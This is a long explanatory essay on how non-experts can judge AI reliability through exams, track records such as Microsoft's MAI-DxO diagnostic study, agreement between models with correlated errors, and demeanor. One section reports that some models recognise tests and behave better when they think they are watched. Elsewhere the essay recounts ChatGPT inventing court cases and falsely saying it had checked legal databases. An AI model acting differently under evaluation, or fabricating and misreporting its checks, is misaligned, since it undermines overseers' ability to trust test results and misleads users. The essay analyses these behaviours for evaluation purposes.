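If a person can solve graduate-level physics problems, nobody checks whether they can add two numbers. Licensing exams rely on the same inference, since testing every easy task would make them impossibly long.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether the same reasoning works for models. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They scored each question's difficulty using people's estimates of how likely an average person was to get it wrong.

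The models made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, but they still solved some very hard questions and failed some very easy ones. Larger models with more training were no better in this respect. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and none of the LLaMA models got even 60% of the easiest questions right. The main exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions, which it answered almost perfectly.

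The newer models also declined fewer questions. Where early models often gave no usable answer, later ones tended to give a wrong answer that looked sensible, and human checkers often missed the errors. Doctors learn in training when to refer a patient to someone else, but further training had made these models less likely to decline a question, even as their exam results improved.

Models have since improved a great deal on easy tasks. The clearest recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that people find simple. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First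 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and the variations, the same five averaged 85.8%. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. The weakest of the 18 models fell to 18.6%.

The top five models succeeded on every group of questions when one success in four was enough, so the drop does not mean that these models lack the ability. A drop of this size does not require unusual inconsistency either. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Even a 3% error rate adds up for someone who uses a model all day.

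Kelly and colleagues used an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. So the best models probably do better on ordinary easy questions than these scores suggest. The researchers also aimed for tasks that most people can do, which is a lower standard than tasks that people never get wrong.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than with text. On text alone, models may have caught up with ordinary people. The website for SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions, used to state that people beat every model tested. That statement is now crossed out, although the human score of 83.7% comes from only nine people.

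A model's success on hard questions is now much better evidence that it will succeed on easy ones than it was in 2024. The evidence is weakest when the easy task requires a different ability. For example, a high score on a written medical exam is poor evidence that a model can read the label in a photograph of a pill bottle.

### Exams written for models

Exams can still be useful. A good exam for a model uses new, secret questions that test the job the model will actually do. New questions can't have been in the training data, and developers can't tune their methods to secret ones. *Humanity's First Exam* goes some way towards this, since it uses new questions and makes only about 20% of them public. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions back, drawing questions at random from the full range of tasks, and including the same question in several wordings. They also mention tests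 that generate new questions automatically.

Testing a model on the actual job removes the need to infer one ability from another. If a hospital wants a model to advise patients, it can watch patients use the model, as the Oxford researchers did, and score their decisions. This costs more than a written exam but comes closer to measuring the model's record on realistic cases.

In some ways a model is easier to examine than a person. Testers can ask it thousands of questions, repeat them and change one detail at a time, which would be too much to ask of a human candidate. The result also applies to every copy of the model that runs with the same settings, whereas each doctor has to sit the exam separately. But if the developer changes the model, the result describes the old version and may not hold for the new one.

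### Licences for clinical AI

Some US policymakers now want to license AI systems to treat patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The current version, from September 2026, would let a state license a company to provide care through AI, including systems that diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case.

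A company would start with a provisional licence for two years and get a full one once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". This is a better test than a written exam because it measures the work itself, and the provisional period resembles a young doctor's supervised practice. But the result would depend heavily on which patients and human providers the state used for the comparison. A system could match doctors on average while missing rare emergencies that almost any doctor would catch.

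The process for granting the provisional licence is weaker. The state would have 90 days to decide on an application, and if it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive the licence based on its own sworn statement. Goldman trusts a credential because independent experts have examined the candidate. A licence granted by default would look the same to a patient, even if no independent expert had examined anything.

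The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, opposes giving AI a doctor's licence and states in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI does not qualify. In *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, the AMA distinguishes AI tools that support care from the practice of medicine. GMJ News' *AI in Medicine Needs Physician-Led Licensure, Not Just Technology Standards* (2026) makes the related argument that doctors should lead licensing decisions so that AI tools are clinically suitable before they reach patients. Doctors are well placed to judge whether advice is good, though they also have a professional interest in how much work goes to machines. They would need help from people who know how models fail, since a panel used to examining humans might not think to ask a model the same question twice.

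Utah has begun with narrow permissions. Scripps News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that early in 2026 the state started a programme in which AI handles prescription refills, which only doctors could do until then. In October, TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) described another programme, in which AI will examine patients and prescribe medication without direct human oversight. It will last one year and cover only mild to moderate acne. A doctor's licence covers far more than the exam tested, which is reasonable because a person who has the tested abilities usually has the others too. Utah's acne programme does not depend on that assumption, because success with acne would not entitle the system to treat anything else.

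## Track records: when past accuracy predicts the next answer

A licence shows that someone passed a test of general ability. A track record is more direct evidence, because it consists of the person's past answers to the same kind of question. But novices can't check an expert's claims, so it is unclear how they could know which past answers were right.

Goldman's solution is to wait until events make the claim checkable. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. When he wrote, around 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in the street in Santa Fe will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such forecasts right, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer has some special way of knowing.

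Similarly, a driver may have no idea what is wrong with a car but can see that it runs after the mechanic fixes it. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation for a right answer when the question has many possible answers. Picking the one medicine that works out of 1,000 at random, on the first try, is about as unlikely as guessing ten yes-or-no questions in a row correctly.

He admits that novices seldom have such records. A juror can't leave the courtroom to check how often each expert witness has been right. Even when records exist, they can mislead, since a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients may have worse results than a less skilled colleague.

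Track records could be much better evidence about AI than about human experts. Testers can run a system on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, and they can give two systems the same cases. They can also use old cases with known outcomes instead of waiting until 2130, as long as the system did not learn those outcomes in training. But unlike people in Santa Fe, who can check the eclipse for themselves, a patient who reads that an AI was right in 83% of cases has to trust whoever chose the cases and marked the answers.

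### Microsoft's diagnostic test

The 83% comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, directs a language model to work through a case as a panel of doctors might. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the researchers used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency department admissions.

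Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe an earlier version of the test, which used only the journal cases. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a man in Argentina with a fever and low blood oxygen. The doctor or AI system could ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, held the full case file and revealed only what the doctor or system asked for. If they ordered a test that the original doctors had never done, the gatekeeper made up a result consistent with the rest of the case, because in pilot runs the reply "Not Available" had given away that they were on the wrong track.

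Another model marked each diagnosis out of five, and a score of four or more counted as correct. Microsoft's doctors independently marked 112 of the diagnoses. They disagreed with the marking model on five of these and thought it had been too strict on four of the five.

MAI-DxO has a single model play five roles. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, for example, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. MAI-DxO, using the same model, considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

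In the 2026 study, the results were:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% with reference materials |
| Emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The 2025 version barred its 21 doctors from using outside resources, partly because they could have found the published cases online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that textbooks and colleagues are central to how doctors work, and that 21 doctors were too few for broad conclusions. The newer study partly addresses the first objection. Doctors scored 22% on the journal cases without references and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). So the restriction had hurt the doctors, but lifting it closed only 14 points of their 61-point gap with the AI.

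The doctors still worked alone, without the specialists a generalist would normally refer such patients to. That matters for deciding whether AI is better than a hospital, but less to someone deciding whether to believe MAI-DxO, who needs to know how often the system is right on cases like theirs.

A more serious limitation for that purpose is that the patients were simulated. The gatekeeper gave accurate answers in clinical language, while the real people in the Oxford experiment often left out important symptoms. The study did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently.

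Researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same hospital tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports. They graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the doctors. The model's lead was much smaller than MAI-DxO's, but the two studies used different systems, cases and marking rules, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. A patient who knew about only one study would judge AI's lead quite differently depending on which one it was.

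### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes no errors in 100 independent cases. That does not show that it never makes errors, because a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake. To find out how high the error rate could be, we can ask what rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is *p* = 2.95%. So if a system makes no errors in 100 cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 3%. If it makes one error, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

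For a record with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same result. A run of 1,000 cases without an error puts the limit at about 0.3%, and showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without an error. AI's greatest advantage is how quickly it can build up a long record. A doctor who meets a rare disease twice a year would need 50 years to see 100 patients with it, while testers with 100 suitable case files could run a model through them in a day.

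The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the 100 cases are 20 cases in five wordings each, a system that gets one wording of a case right will probably get the other four right. At worst, the test counts as only 20 cases, and the limit is about 14% instead of 3%.

Relying on a track record also assumes that somebody notices every error. A user who has had 100 seemingly good answers from a chatbot has usually checked only a few of them. If the user notices one error in three, a chatbot that is wrong 9% of the time will seem to be wrong 3% of the time.

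Sampling error also matters for systems that make mistakes. MAI-DxO's 83.2% accuracy was measured on 304 cases, so its accuracy on a large supply of similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 87%. This range accounts only for chance in which cases were included, not for the possibility that the next patient's case is of a different kind.

### When the mix of cases changes

A system's overall accuracy depends on what people ask it. Take a system that is right on 99% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. If 5% of its cases are unusual, its accuracy is:

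0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97%

If half are unusual, it is:

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5%

The share of wrong answers rises from about 3% to 20.5%, even though the system hasn't changed. This could easily happen in practice, for example if a hospital tested a system on all its patients and then used it only for those its own doctors couldn't diagnose.

Even when overall accuracy is 97%, about two-thirds of the errors come from the few unusual cases. Someone with an unusual case should therefore expect 60% accuracy rather than 97%. But patients often can't tell whether their case is unusual, since working that out is part of the diagnosis.

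Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on journal cases, which are harder than those most patients bring. The doctors scored higher on the more ordinary emergency cases than on the journal cases, while MAI-DxO scored three points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The two sets also contain different amounts of information, so this is not good evidence that MAI-DxO does worse on ordinary cases. But it gives no support for assuming that the system would do better on them, as people do.

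Nori and colleagues note that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have, because none of the patients in their journal cases were healthy or had a harmless condition. The emergency records probably don't help much either, since hospitals don't usually admit people who are well.

When few people are seriously ill, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 1,000 people who ask about a symptom are seriously ill. A system identifies 8 of them, but it also diagnoses a serious illness in 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. About six out of seven of its alarms are then false. A test of only sick patients would show just that the system identified 80% of the illnesses.

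### New versions, prompts and tools

People's abilities usually change slowly, so a surgeon's results from last year are a fair guide to this year's. But developers can replace an AI model overnight and keep its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime had fallen from 84% to 51%.

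In the first draft of their paper, they tested the models only on prime numbers, and the fall was even larger, from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with other numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost none prime. The March version's 98% was not evidence of skill, because it nearly always answered "prime" and every number in the original test was prime.

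A fault that disappears is also hard to interpret. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly criticized, its developer may have improved the chatbot generally or fixed only that answer. Users can find out which by asking new questions of the same kind, but not by repeating the original one.

Goldman thinks an expert's proven track record can also count in favor of the people that expert trains, since they plausibly have comparable knowledge and methods. Similar reasoning applies to a new version of a model, because the same company usually trains it with similar methods, and most new versions are better overall. But an improvement on average can hide a decline on one task. For example, a later version of GPT-4 did worse on questions about prime numbers. Testers can check for such declines by repeating the old test on the new version before anyone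 relies on it, which they can't do with a surgeon.

The way a model is used can affect its accuracy as much as a change to the model itself. In the 2025 tests, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the journal cases correctly with a simple prompt. Inside MAI-DxO, without a spending limit, it reached 81.9% and ordered much cheaper tests. When several simulated panels worked on each case and another panel chose between their answers, it reached 85.5%. Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. As with GPT-4's bar exam score, these results apply to the whole setup, so someone who asks the same model about a symptom in an ordinary chat window should not expect MAI-DxO's accuracy.

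### Tests that a model recognizes

Most drivers are more careful during a driving test than on an ordinary day. Similarly, AI companies and outside evaluators reported in 2025 and 2026 that some language models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Before answering, these models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and some behaved better when they did.

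More test cases don't solve this problem. If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests but recognizes every one as a test, the calculation above puts its rate of bad behaviour below 0.03% only in situations it takes for tests. A long record is some protection with people, because few can keep up an act for years, but a model doesn't have to keep one up if it can judge separately whether each conversation is a test.

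The evidence is mostly about conduct, such as deceiving users or breaking rules, so it is a weaker reason to doubt records of factual accuracy. A model that recognizes an exam question about kidneys may work harder on it, but it can't use knowledge it doesn't have. The risk is greater when the honest answer is unwelcome. For instance, a model might correct a user's mistake in what looks like a test but let the same mistake pass in an ordinary conversation.

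Testers can make their cases look more like real use, though a model may still detect differences. Checking a random sample of real conversations avoids this problem. It is harder, because someone has to find the right answers afterwards and users have to agree to let others read what they wrote.

### What people infer from one good answer

Most users never see a test report, so they guess what else a model can do from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make these guesses. It uses about 19,000 examples of people judging where else a model would succeed, based on what it had got right or wrong. The questions came from 79 tasks in two large benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench.

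People generalized consistently enough that the researchers could train software to predict their judgements. But the language models often did not perform as people expected, so more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes mattered more.

A stronger model can give worse results than a weaker one if people are worse at judging where it fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak model makes so many obvious mistakes that people trust it with only 20 questions out of 100, and it gets 19 of them right. A stronger model would get 85 of the 100 right. People are impressed and trust it with 90, of which it gets 78 right and 12 wrong. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 10, the weak model scores 9 and the stronger one scores −42.

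This is a particular problem for track records, since a record is useful only if people know which new questions resemble the old ones. People have a lifetime of practice at judging this for human experts. They know that a good heart surgeon probably understands blood pressure but may know nothing about tax.

Vafa and colleagues tested models that are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that the best newer models rarely fail easy questions on a single try, which should make people's expectations more accurate for questions in text. Expectations about images may not improve, because a user impressed by a model's writing has little reason to expect mistakes there. People may also check better models less, which would make each remaining failure more harmful.

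### The James-Rudner-Douglas thesis

Magnus argues that testing a source on a topic the questioner knows usually works with people, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did. The test can fail with a chatbot, and his example is the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a name from the philosophy of science that appears in only a handful of papers. The thesis is related to a much better-known argument about inductive risk, which holds that scientists should consider the harm a mistake would do when deciding how much evidence to demand.

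When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it said it had no information. He then asked about inductive risk, and after that about how it related to the thesis. Answers to the first question could be quite good, but answers to the second ran to several paragraphs and were often terrible. In one exchange, ChatGPT said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, an error anyone could spot from the thesis's name. In others it gave the right surnames, James, Rudner and Douglas, and a reader could easily have believed the false claims that followed.

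Testing the chatbot therefore did harm in two ways. The good answer about inductive risk gave the user a reason to trust the next one. It also became part of the conversation the model used to produce that next answer, and the user got a made-up answer instead of a harmless "no information".

The example worked with ChatGPT 3.5 from its release in late 2022 to the end of 2023. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. A correct answer from a current model would not show that the underlying problem had gone away. Magnus's article discusses the example and is free online, so the model may have been trained on it or may find it with a web search.

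The underlying problem has probably become smaller, but there is reason to expect some of it to remain, because models learn most reliably what many texts repeat, and laypeople mostly know the same things. The questions a layperson can check the answers to are therefore likely to be among the easiest for a model. If the model stops being reliable somewhere beyond the user's own knowledge, where the user can't notice, that is less of a coincidence than Magnus suggests. A good answer about inductive risk is still evidence that the model knows some philosophy of science, but it is much weaker evidence that the model knows a term only a few papers use.

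A better home test uses obscure facts that the user knows, such as the history of a small town or the details of an unusual job. Each question should go in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The user can also ask about a theory that doesn't exist, to see whether the model describes it anyway.

### What a usable record must state

Anyone applying a track record to a new question needs to know which version of the system produced it, on what tasks, with how many cases, under what marking rules and in what conditions. Courts ask about the known error rate of a forensic method for a similar reason. Microsoft's 2025 test is unusually well documented, so readers can see how much it differs from a typical conversation with a chatbot about a symptom.

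| | Microsoft's 2025 test | A person asking a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Version | MAI-DxO running on o3 | Whichever model the company currently offers |
| Tasks | Difficult published cases, with no healthy patients | Often common complaints, many of them harmless |
| Sample | 304 consecutive cases, including 56 recent ones kept aside until the method was final | A single case |
| Scoring | At least 4 out of 5 from an AI judge, which doctors checked on 112 diagnoses | The user may never learn the right answer |
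| Conditions | Exact answers from software that held the full case file | A patient who may not know which symptoms matter |

Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized those. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 cases as on the older ones, so memorization is unlikely to explain its score. The other differences in the table need new tests. The most useful would be to try the current version on ordinary patients, including healthy ones, and follow them until the right diagnosis is known.

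## Second opinions: what agreement among AI systems is worth

A patient who can't find out a doctor's track record can still ask a second doctor, and most people feel surer of a diagnosis when both doctors give it. A second opinion from AI takes seconds, since the user can ask another company's chatbot or ask the same one again. But matching answers may both be right or may share the same mistake, and a novice can't tell which by reading them.

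### When a second believer adds evidence

Goldman describes cases in which extra believers add no evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people makes it no more credible than hearing it from one if all four simply passed it on.

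He explains this with the likelihood ratio. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim H. Learning that X believes it multiplies the odds that H is true by:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

Learning that Y believes it too multiplies the odds again, by:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

A blind follower of X is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so this second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, but just as often when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

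Y might do this by reaching the belief separately, as a second eyewitness does, or a second laboratory that runs its own experiment. Y might also examine X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and find that those objections fail. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, because they criticize one another. But he would not tell a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, since reliability and independence can matter more than numbers.

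Suppose a user has no idea whether the answer to a question is yes or no, so the odds are even. A source that is right 80% of the time says yes, which raises the odds of yes to 4 to 1. The user then asks a second source, which also says yes.

| Second source | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Odds after it agrees | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
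| Partly dependent | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

All of these second sources are right 80% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't show what a second opinion is worth. The independent source exposes 80% of the first source's mistakes by contradicting them, the partly dependent one exposes 40%, and the copy exposes none.

Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. Agreement from the partly dependent source raises the user's confidence from 80% to 86%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%, because the two sources are equally accurate.

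### How often models make the same mistake

Two chatbots from rival companies may be less independent than two doctors from different hospitals. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

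In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, across 1,800 pairings. Their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. In all three datasets, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Simply counting how often two models agree would not show this. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, because they are usually both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

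similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Observed agreement includes the probabilities each model gives to all the options, so two models can count as similar even if their top choices differ slightly. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two benchmarks, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

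They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and the markers favoured models similar to themselves. One large model from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A second chatbot asked to check the first one's answer may approve a mistake it would have made itself.

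Newer models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The partly dependent source in the table has an error correlation of 0.5 with the first source, so it reasonably represents two leading models on this task.

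If two models are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second model's agreement raises the probability that the first is right from 92% to about 95%. If their errors were independent, agreement would raise it to 99%. The correlation is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.68, because each model made only about 30 mistakes on the 400 questions.

Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but a user would not have known which one to believe. Weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain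 the whole gap.

Human experts share mistakes too, but AI models may share more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research in which the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from different questions. Some of the models' correlation was also unavoidable, since all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and two human raters judged why students went wrong in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did before settling their differences, but the models' majority verdict matched the final human labels no better than the best single model did.

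### Why models share mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that many web pages repeat can end up in all of those models. They also train models on other models' answers, which can pass on mistakes directly. Some models are built on the same base model. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of them apparently built on the other's text model, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Developers may also reward similar kinds of answers in later training.

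How much each cause contributes is still unclear. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors, but this did not explain the similarity between accurate models. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that similar feedback makes models alike. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further with reinforcement learning, the models' errors became slightly less correlated. That training run was short and used only about 200 examples, so it is weak evidence about the much longer training of commercial models.

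The questions may cause some of the shared errors. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong option, which could mislead two people who had never met. Other shared errors come from conventions. For example, *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports that models answering graduate science questions gave a quantity from thermochemistry in the usual textbook unit. A human chemist who learned from the same textbooks might do the same.

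### Asking again, asking another model and asking a person

Asking a model the same question again shows whether its answer is stable. An answer that changes between attempts may be a guess, so researchers repeat questions to detect invented answers. A stable answer rules out a random slip but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little repetition can help. They asked 15 small models for rough estimates of 529 quantities and averaged 30 answers from the same model. This typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and had not leaned in either direction, it would have fallen by at least 74%. A standard formula converts *n* answers with an average error correlation of *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

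effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

When the answers all came from one model, the correlation between them (*r*) was about 0.91, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. When they came from different models, *r* was 0.59 and they were worth 1.65 independent answers.

Asking a model to confirm its own answer doesn't provide an independent check, and it can give false reassurance. Magnus recalls two American lawyers who in 2023 cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing.

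Asking a second model can reveal mistakes that only the first one makes. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Using a model from a different family therefore helps, but the errors still overlap a good deal.

A person can help because people make different kinds of mistakes from AI systems. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared models with groups of three online workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The groups were slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall, but on 12.7% of all questions they were right and Sonnet was wrong.

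Doctors can also catch diagnoses that models miss. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 written cases. Four of the five models did better than the average doctor. Yet when a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Groups that combined doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models.

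This advantage may shrink as models improve. On most datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right and the human wrong far more often than the reverse. People and models also sometimes make similar mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and model forecasting errors were positively correlated, which is unsurprising when models learn from what people write.

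The person should also answer before seeing what the AI said. When Shi and colleagues showed workers three possible answers from Sonnet, the groups were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, compared with 36.7% without help. This was not a randomized comparison, but it fits the film experiments, in which people readily adopted an AI's wrong answers. If a doctor reads the chatbot's diagnosis first, the doctor's own opinion may partly repeat it. The same may happen with two doctors who separately consult the same chatbot, and their patient would have no way of knowing that the two opinions had a common source.

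### What partial independence is worth

Consulting several different models is more useful than Magnus suggests, though Magnus's view that several chatbots are little better than one is about right for repeated answers from one model. When Liu gave the same 500 maths problems to Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, all four agreed on 85% of them, and the shared answer was right in 99.5% of those cases.

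On the graduate science questions, a unanimous answer was right 77% of the time, while the panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of all the questions. But the figures imply that the four models were unanimous on just 26 of the 198 questions and wrong on six of those. Liu calls the share of all questions that get a unanimous wrong answer the *shared-error floor*. It was 3% on these questions and 0.4% on the maths problems. Comparing the four models' answers could not have revealed those mistakes, so a user would need a source outside the panel to catch them.

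Testers can measure the value of a second opinion by giving both sources questions with known answers. They count how often the second source agrees with the first when the first is right, and how often it agrees when the first is wrong. Goldman's second ratio is the rate of agreement on right answers divided by the rate on wrong ones. The test questions should resemble the ones people will ask, since results differed so much between maths and science.

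For larger panels, an average correlation can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered a test so that a group of models with the same bias failed together. The effective number of independent models appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable. A more independent panel can also be less accurate. When the researchers added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

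Few users could run such tests themselves, but leaderboards could run them because they already hold many models' answers to the same questions. Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track how similar the models' errors are.

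## Demeanor: manner, fluency and warmth

A person who has only one adviser and can't look up that adviser's record can still watch how the adviser behaves. Lawyers use the word *demeanor* for a witness's face, body and voice, as distinct from the words. Chatbots have no faces, but most write smoothly and sound friendly, and people respond to those qualities much as they would in a witness.

### The theory that a lie shows

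Courts have treated demeanor as evidence of honesty because they assumed that a liar knows the truth and that the effort of hiding it shows in a hesitation or an averted gaze. *Would you believe it?* (Leggatt, 2022), a lecture to family lawyers by a then justice of the UK Supreme Court, quotes a House of Lords judge who wrote in 1919 that even "the turns of an eyelid" could leave an impression that could not be reproduced on a printed page. In a poll of the audience of about 200 before the lecture, 85% thought that demeanor might offer important information about a witness's honesty.

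Several legal rules depend on the belief that demeanor helps show whether a witness is truthful. According to *Demeanor* (Wellborn, 1991), this belief is one reason witnesses normally have to testify in person and appeal courts defer to the judge who saw them. California's Evidence Code lists demeanor first among the factors that bear on a witness's truthfulness, and under the state's standard civil jury instructions, jurors may still consider how a witness looked, acted and spoke. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on the same belief in 2012 when it decided that a judge may sometimes order a witness to remove a face veil.

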